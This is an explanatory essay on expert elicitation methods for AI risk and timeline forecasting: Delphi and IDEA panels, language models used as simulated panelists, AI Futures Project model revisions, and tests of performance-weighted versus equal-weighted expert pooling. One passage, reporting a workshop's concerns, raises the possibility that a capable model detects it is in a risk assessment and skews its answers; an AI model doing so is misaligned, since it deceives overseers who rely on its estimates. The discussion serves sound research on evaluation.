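For a yes-or-no event, such as whether an automated AI researcher will exist by March 2028, IDEA drops the fourth question, and the expert gives only a lowest, highest and best probability. Hanea and colleagues admit that the lowest and highest probabilities have no clear meaning for an event that happens once or never, and ask for them mainly to make people think harder about the best estimate.

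### Whether discussion improves the answers

In the tournament, 150 participants, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, worked in groups of about ten and answered some of 155 questions about world events. Among those whose Brier scores changed after discussion, most improved. Among people who answered at least 20 questions, those who posted more comments and read more of the shared material had better scores.

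This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement. Hanea and colleagues had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again. Keen participants may also simply be better forecasters.

The participants' ranges also became narrower after discussion, and the narrowing was not significantly related to how active they had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident just from seeing other people's ranges. This is a concern because confidence was barely related to accuracy in these data.

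### Three studies of AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods to estimate the harm AI might do, but not yet to forecast when it will automate research. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA for a pilot study with Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at creating malware, one step of a cyberattack, if it had an AI model that could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts considered five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they had 7.5 minutes to read and answer, 5 to discuss, and 2.5 to answer again.

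Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The remaining five put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest puzzles. The study used no seed questions.

Discussion seems to have corrected at least one answer. On the easiest puzzle, one participant went from 75% to 30%, while the two others in the group stayed at about 25%. On harder puzzles it had a different effect. Murray and colleagues had split the experts into two groups, and these are the answers for the fourth puzzle:

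| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Members of each group came closer to agreement, but the two groups moved further apart. Group A decided that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B decided that performance on tidy puzzles is poor evidence of performance on messy real work. Five people are too few to prove anything, but forecasters of automated AI research also disagree about how much success on tidy tasks implies about the ability to do a whole job.

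A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chances of success and the damage in one ransomware scenario. The researchers asked each expert for 50 four-part answers per round, covering ten such quantities at five levels of AI capability. The experts worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, then worked alone again. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer instead of stretching the ranges by the IDEA formula, then gave all nine experts equal weight.

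This study had no seed questions either. As a substitute, the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. It shows which experts allowed for the possibility that their colleagues were right, but not whose estimates were accurate. The researchers note that all nine could be far from the truth, and they advise against using the study's exact figures for decisions.

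The largest of these studies is a Delphi, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of risk. The panel estimated that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safeguards, the panel's estimate for every risk stayed above 5%.

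The published figures are plain averages over the panel, not weighted by performance on seed questions. Saeri and colleagues say the averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Some ambiguity also remained after three rounds. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is surely much easier to reach, so two experts who both said 15% may have had very different events in mind. Several experts said their ratings for a question about harm to AI systems themselves reflected confusion about the framing, and the researchers left that risk out of their main chart.

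### Language models as panelists

Months of work yielded only nine volunteers out of 43. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses language models because so few people know both AI and a particular area of risk. In the December study, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and had each "expert" estimate the same quantities as the people. On average, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. A second round barely changed the quality of the model's estimates, so the researchers used only one.

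Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller imitation of Delphi. Five copies of a model, each with its own persona, answer with reasons. Another copy mediates by summarising the answers without names, and the panelists then revise their answers. Because nobody can check an estimate of future risk, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one.

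The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimated scores well. Across three benchmarks, their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks, so the models had been using what they knew about the agents.

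These correlations are weaker support for simulated Delphi than they look. The test used a single round, so it measured the models' knowledge, not the value of deliberation. Filling a gap in a table of known results is also much easier than estimating something nobody has observed. On one benchmark, part of the correlation came from telling easy kinds of task from hard ones, and the correlation within a kind of task averaged 0.71. The panelists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

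Five personas on one model also cannot stand in for five experts. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the first difference fell to 0.5 and the second only to 4.4. A panel drawn from one model therefore ends up with nearly identical estimates, and it would be a mistake to read that agreement as certainty.

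ForecastBench, a continuing test that puts the same kinds of questions to AI systems and people, provides stronger evidence that models can forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that these systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

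Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human data in the comparison date from 2024. The Institute agrees that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time. But a live contest gave much the same result. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

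Neither result transfers directly to questions about automated AI research. As Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, whereas forecasting a date requires a full distribution. Risk models also depend on conditional questions, such as how likely an outcome is if AI reaches a certain level. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on these, and that experts there thought the models still trailed the best people on them.

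### When the model has seen the answer

An analyst could test a simulated expert with seed questions, but the answers may have been in the language model's training data. It could then give very narrow ranges around the right values and receive most of the weight in a classical-model study, even if it had nothing useful to contribute on the target question. Letting the language model search the web creates the same problem, since an article written after the event can reveal the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that models beat superforecasters, because the researchers had tested the models on events that were already decided, and many admitted that information had leaked.

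Lorenz and Fritz checked in two ways whether the models were recalling scores from memory. When they asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any context, the errors were 13 to 19 points, roughly three to four times those in the main test. When they counted only agents whose scores came out after each model's training data ended, the errors rose only slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. So memory probably explains little of that result. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, which, as Epoch AI says, rules out contamination from training data. But the analyst has to wait for the answers, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

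*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts, raises further concerns that better seed questions wouldn't resolve. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) worry about circularity, since the AI systems giving the estimates are built in the same way as those being assessed. A capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers. The worry seems especially relevant to automated AI research, where the model would be estimating when its own successors will do that research. Policymakers may also refuse to rely on a simulated panel even if it forecasts as well as people do.

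Jackson and colleagues are hardly more confident in human panels than in simulated experts. Agreement with human experts proves little when the human groups disagree with each other, as they did on Cybench. They also see the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to make up for poor tests of AI systems, which moves the uncertainty into experts' judgments without reducing it. They would use simulated experts in a structured process with human oversight, and call for much more validation.

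### What discussion can fix, and what it can spread

Discussion is best at removing ambiguity. A group that had to forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL would soon notice that the first implies the second, and could agree on what "task" and "occupation" cover. The 69-year gap between the two dates would probably shrink a lot, although nobody can say in advance which date would move.

The 17-year gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions is harder to resolve through discussion, because there is no misunderstanding to clear up. A facilitator could get each expert to reconcile the two answers, but that wouldn't make the result more accurate. IDEA's four questions are a third format, in which people name years and then attach a probability to them, and ESPAI doesn't show whether that makes dates earlier or later. Discussion also may not remove effects that influence everyone in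 the same way. In the Cybench study, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, and both groups saw the same order.

Discussion can do harm when it makes people's errors more alike. Let each of *n* experts have an individual error of typical size σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of these errors. The typical error of their average is then

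σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With nine experts, an individual error of 20 years and no correlation, the error of the group's average is 6.7 years. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.5 without making anyone more accurate, the group's error would be 14.9 years. To break even, discussion would have to cut each person's error from 20 years to about 9. Hanea and colleagues report that in the forecasting tournament, answers were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before. But those questions concerned world events within the next year, and somebody in a group of ten could often find a decisive piece of news, which nobody can do for a question about 2040.

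Lorenz and Fritz found a case in which discussion spread an error. The ransomware questionnaire gave an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid, along with the share of victims who paid, 30%. The analysts wanted an estimate of the average among victims who paid, and the human experts read the question that way. Four of the five Claude panelists instead multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. When the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this panelist called itself an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panelist with the intended reading kept to it and explained that the others had probably mixed up two quantities. Rewording the question fixed the problem in both panels, and every panelist then started within 6% of $550,000.

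Human groups can do the same whenever most members share a mistake and the summary reports numbers more prominently than reasons. Forecasters of AI progress may share a mistake that none of them can see. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that AI did so within months. If those forecasters had discussed the question together, they would probably have become more confident in the 5% estimate.

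Without seed questions to identify such a panel, the best available safeguard is to run two or more groups separately, as in the Cybench study, and to publish both their first and second answers. If Murray and colleagues had convened only Group B, they would have reported a unanimous 33% for the fourth puzzle, with no sign that another group would estimate nearly 60%.

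## The case for models and scenarios over elicited dates

Running two panels can show that they disagree, but a number such as 33% doesn't show which assumption produced it. Some forecasters therefore give panels a smaller role. The AI Futures Project puts its assumptions into a model, so anyone can change them and see how far the date moves. Researchers at RAND think dates for advanced AI are too uncertain to plan around, whoever produces them, and would instead use forecasts to build scenarios.

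### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why the group doesn't simply poll experts. Experts are far from a consensus, most seem not to have thought much about the question, and the dates in ESPAI varied hugely with the definition used. The group doesn't fully trust its own model either, but it thinks a model makes the reasoning visible and that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

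The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The calculation starts from METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, *R*, and works out when the trend will reach it. If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

*D* × log₂(*R*/*H*).

The group uses the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the usual 50% horizon. For illustration, we can assume that the 80% horizon is now one hour and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

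| Horizon an automated coder needs | Wait if it doubles every 5.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 year | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |

The full model adjusts this trend for three possible effects. Growth in computing power and staff may slow as companies run short of chips, money or energy. AI may speed up progress by helping with research. Each doubling of the horizon may also come more easily than the last, because the group expects AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite.

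That last possibility makes a large difference. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Eleven doublings, enough to get from an hour to a year, then take 27 months instead of the 44 they would take at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the same eleven take 74 months.

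The group runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates. After the automated coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. It continues to a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make all human researchers obsolete.

### Guesses inside the model

The group has data for only some of the inputs and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just the one for whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is wider than the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two question formats, but here a reader can see the cause. METR's alternative has eight parameters,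 which makes it easier to check, but leaving a factor out is also a judgement, since it means assuming the factor has no effect.

The authors also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found and because training data might run short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, kept his version's median but widened the range in both directions.

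### A year of revisions

The December model replaced one the group built for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later, and most of that shift came from changes to the modelling, not from new evidence about AI. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and the computing power that experiments need. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much partly capable AI speeds up research.

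The group published a breakdown of how many years each change accounted for. Nobody can do this for the 13-year shift in ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the group's earlier model had a bug, which would have misled anyone who relied on it.

The authors' medians for the automated coder then moved earlier:

| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% and 90% quantiles, August |
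|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

The December medians come from the April post, which puts Lifland's slightly earlier than the December post did.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the move in April. METR had revised its measurements, which made the trend steeper, and new models had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

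METR can measure the doubling time, but nobody can measure the required horizon before an automated coder exists, so the model depended on Kokotajlo's impression of one product. In the simple calculation above, with a doubling every four months, his change to the required horizon brings the automated coder forward by about six months. Asking ten specialists to estimate the required horizon would be eliciting expert judgement, and relying on Kokotajlo's estimate was in effect the same method with one expert.

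By August, the group doubted whether *any* finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

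Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between two estimates. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027. The staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Experts on IDEA panels also take account of colleagues' opinions, but they follow a stated procedure when they do so.

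All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But he had picked the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views.

The biggest change came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This implies AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

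All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Because the automated coder comes first in the model, their dates for that milestone have presumably moved earlier too.

One of their methods was to keep only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is sensible if the original spread of inputs was reasonable, but it discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations and relies on the ones with the most extreme guesses. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the authors hadn't yet worked out why the model had been so wrong.

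The 80% figure is itself a subjective estimate, which METR introduced with "We guess". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. With AI's share fixed at 80%, its contribution would range from 1.1 to 2.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If AI's share were 40%, its contribution would fall to about 1.4. The year's largest revision therefore depended heavily on an expert judgement that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

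### Planning for a range of dates

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, accept that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they rate specific dates as a weak signal. There are no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. Small teams build the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to replicate them.

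Sarma and colleagues would treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In their view, some AI policies, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether the technology arrives in 2030 or 2050, while others, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs, make sense only for certain dates. Governments should start on the first group now and state which dates the second group depends on.

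Responses can also depend on events instead of years. Security measures would take effect when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability. Help for workers would start when job losses appear, although governments would have to build the means of delivering it beforehand. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete several-week software projects unaided, or when it automates more than half of AI research.

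Later in the report, however, they warn against treating such events as automatic triggers, because AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. The warning is fair, but it weakens the proposal. If no event commits a government to act, it can keep reassessing until it's too late. They also concede that on the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

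Political uncertainty is another reason for planners to think in scenarios. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical progress, while politics and economics increasingly determine what happens and are much harder to predict. The AI Futures Project's dates leave out most of this because they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when AI research will actually be automated also needs to account for possible government intervention.

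Scenarios can be tested if they contain enough detail. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and the result depended on the method, since the original analysis gave 75% when it averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

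RAND's account of the surveys needs checking against the originals. Language models drafted most of RAND's report, while human researchers directed the work, corrected errors and checked the references. The summary still says that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, although Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption. The report also sometimes defines HLMI as matching a typical person in most human professions, which is a much easier standard to meet than ESPAI's "every task".

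These mistakes make the 69-year gap between the two milestones look like a sensible allowance for slow adoption. The report doesn't show whether a language model or a person introduced them. They don't undermine the planning advice, which requires only that the dates be very uncertain.

### Why planners and models still need elicitation

People who favour elicitation can reply that scenario planning still requires probabilities. No government can prepare for everything, and planners who call a scenario "plausible" are applying a probability threshold without stating it. Suppose that preparing for automated AI research by the end of 2028 costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if automation arrived by then. On expected cost alone, preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. Calling the scenario "plausible" doesn't settle whether to prepare, because the word could mean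 2% or 30%. If the members of an expert panel all gave probabilities between 15% and 60%, they would disagree a lot about the date, but every estimate would justify preparing.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and want researchers to find out how to turn each forecaster's accuracy into a weight for longer-term predictions. This weighting is close to Cooke's classical model, with the short-term milestones as seed questions. They call extending it to long-range forecasts an open problem.

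Elicitation could also supply a model's inputs. An analyst could ask a panel for quantiles of each uncertain parameter and use the model to combine them, much as the NUREG-1150 nuclear study did. This may suit AI researchers better than naming a year, since they presumably know more about how a shortage of computing power delays experiments than about what AI will be able to do in 2040.

Forecasts of some inputs can be scored within a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20% and 80% quantiles of about 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than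 her forecast range. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

Estimates of the horizon that an automated coder needs can't be scored this way, because the true value becomes known only when the automated coder arrives. An analyst could weight experts by how accurately they predict next year's horizon, but that might not identify who is best at judging the required one. Asking several people separately would at least show how much they disagree, but it would not have caught the faults in the model behind *AI 2027*, some of which were in the equations. Finding such faults takes independent replication and competing models, both of which Sarma and colleagues recommend.

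## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Analysts who use Cooke's classical model in other fields have published experts' answers to hundreds of seed questions, which can be used to test whether weighting experts by their scores gives better forecasts than weighting them equally. It usually does, but by much less than the earliest comparisons suggested, and mainly because the score-weighted forecasts have narrower ranges.

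### Testing the weights on other questions

The easiest check is in-sample. The analyst weights the experts by their scores on the seed questions, combines their answers to those same questions, and scores the combination as if it were another expert. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies tested this way. This is weak evidence, because the analyst has favoured the experts who did well on these questions and has often picked the cutoff that gives the combination its best score on them.

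An out-of-sample test scores a combination on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Ideally these would be the target questions, but analysts consult experts when nobody can observe the answers soon. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they set the weights on some of the seed questions and compare the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations on the rest. With ten seed questions, they might set the weights on eight and test on the other two, then repeat for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and average the results.

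The weights depend heavily on luck when the training set is small, but enlarging it leaves fewer questions for the test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, recommend using 80% of the questions for training because the resulting weights resemble the original study's weights.

### From 14 panels to 49

Cooke and Goossens compared the two kinds of weights in-sample when they published the data from the method's first 45 studies. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs out-of-sample. Clemen took 14 panels, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 panels. If each were equally likely to do better on any panel, performance weights would win at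 least 9 about 21% of the time. Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised.

Cooke's main objection is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the record equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses fit the first expert four times as well as the second. The first expert now gets 80% of the weight, so the combination gives tails only a 32% chance, and it is then scored on the removed tail. Similarly, when a head is removed, the combination gives heads only a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the combination's likelihood is about 1% of that of a constant 50% forecast.

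The bias is real, but the example is a worst case because the two experts are exactly tied. With seven heads and three tails, removing any one toss hardly changes the combined forecast.

Cooke's own test used the 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions. According to Colson and Cooke, he split each panel's questions in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Lin and Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to 28 panels in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weights. A year later they applied it to 40 panels and found no significant difference.

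Some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match the published ones, and Cooke (2016) lists the discrepancies in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. For a panel on space debris, Lin and Cheng gave the performance-weighted combination a score of 0.000006, while the published figure is 0.25. For six of the 28 panels, Cooke couldn't tell which study they had used. Some of the published figures came from old software that used a crude approximation, so some of the errors may be in those figures.

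In 2014 Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions into a training set and a test set, instead of choosing one. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways, and 17 questions in 131,070. Across 62 panels this gave 75 million predictions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of them. But these predictions reuse the same seed questions, so the number of panels is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of predictions.

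Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and ran it on 33 newer panels, conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The table compares combined scores (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) for performance weights and equal weights. A ratio above 1 means performance weights scored higher, and the last column gives the geometric mean over the panels.

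| Test | Panels | Performance weights ahead | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample, 2017 | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Every split, 2014 | 62 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Every split, 2017 | 33 | 23 | 1.32 |
| 80% for training, 2017 | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| 80% for training, 2020 | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

For the 33 panels, the advantage of performance weights over equal weights fell from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44 when the weights were tested on questions not used to fit them. The factor also varied a lot between panels, from 7.5 for one on flight crew errors to 0.44 for one on surgical procedures, where equal weights did more than twice as well. Equal weights also did better in six other panels, including an early one on ice sheets.

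If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 26 of 33 panels about one time in a thousand, and at least 42 of 49 about two times in ten million. These figures treat every panel as an independent trial, but eight of the 33 panels assessed grants for the same client, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and performance weights won all eight. Counting those eight as one panel leaves 19 wins out of 26, and at least that many wins would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. The advantage is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published probabilities suggest.

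### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

Performance weights had the higher combined score because their forecasts were more informative, although their average statistical accuracy was lower. On the test questions, Cooke and colleagues found an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither result is bad. In the 33-panel study, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide.

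Equal weights are therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about calibration. A decision-maker may reasonably accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but two test questions can hardly show whether the range is too narrow. If a combination's 90% ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time, both answers would still fall inside them 49% of the time, compared with 81% if the ranges were well calibrated.

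The advantage also depends on whether the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In the 49 panels, the ratio of scores was 2.1 where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier working paper on the 49 panels, reports that only 133 of 516 experts (26%) passed the calibration test at the 5% level. The share was the same among the 530 experts counted later. Most panels had at least one or two experts who passed.

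### Averaging quantiles and averaging distributions

"Equal weights" can mean averaging the experts' quantiles or averaging their probability distributions. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a combined range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but lies outside both. Averaging the distributions gives a combined range from just above 0 to just below 11, with most of the probability near the two ends.

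Averaging quantiles is easier, and Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended it in 2013. It makes sense when experts differ only by small random errors around a shared centre, because averaging their distributions would widen ranges that are already wide enough. But real panels often include confident experts who contradict each other. When Cooke scored averaged quantiles on the 33 panels, they failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 and at the 0.1% level in nine.

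This distinction matters for the best-known figures in favour of performance weights. In 2019, Cooke and colleagues compared three methods with a plain average of the experts' medians, which is a form of quantile averaging. They reported that the medians of performance-weighted distributions improved prediction error by 58%, performance-weighted averages of the experts' medians by 43%, and the medians of equally weighted distributions by 29%.

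They calculated these figures by dividing the baseline's distance from the truth by the alternative's distance, question by question, and taking the geometric mean. "58%" means that the baseline's error was 1.58 times as large. The reduction in error is therefore 1 − 1/1.58, or 37%. The published version in 2020 changed the 58% to 65% and the 29% to 46%. This table converts all the figures to a scale on which the baseline's error is 100:

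| Forecast | Error, 2019 figures | Error, 2020 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average of medians | 100 | 100 |
| Median of equally weighted distributions | 78 | 68 |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 70 | – |
| Median of performance-weighted distributions | 63 | 61 |

In the 2020 figures, averaging distributions instead of medians cuts the error from 100 to 68 and requires no seed questions. Performance weights cut it further, to 61. This smaller gain is probably overstated, since the weights appear to come from the same questions as the errors. Cooke and colleagues also counted the forecasts that came within 10% of the true value. Of 569 questions, 94 had such a forecast with performance weights and 81 with equally weighted distributions.

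AI Impacts averages probabilities, so its survey gets most of this gain if the result carries over to dates. An IDEA panel that averages its members' limits and best guesses would not get it. The choice between the two methods can make a large difference for dates, as it did for Elena and Farid.

### Are the differences between experts just noise?

A defender of equal weights might say that high scores on ten questions are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. Under it, differences in score within a panel come from tiredness, distraction or the choice of questions rather than lasting differences between people.

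To test whether differences in experts' scores are only luck, researchers shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels. For each seed question, they dealt the panel's answers at random to made-up experts, so that each ended up with a full set of answers from various people. They scored this made-up panel and repeated the process 1,000 times for each real panel. If the differences are only luck, a real panel's scores should look like those of its shuffled versions. If some experts really are better calibrated, shuffling will mix their answers with everyone else's and shrink the differences.

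Experts A and B from the earlier example had statistical accuracy scores of 0.83 and 0.00026, which average 0.42. Shuffling would typically give each made-up expert about half of A's answers and half of B's. One might have counts of (1, 2, 4, 3) in the four bins and the other (0, 3, 4, 3), which give scores of about 0.05 and 0.06. The average score would then fall to about 0.05, because neither made-up expert is as reliable as A.

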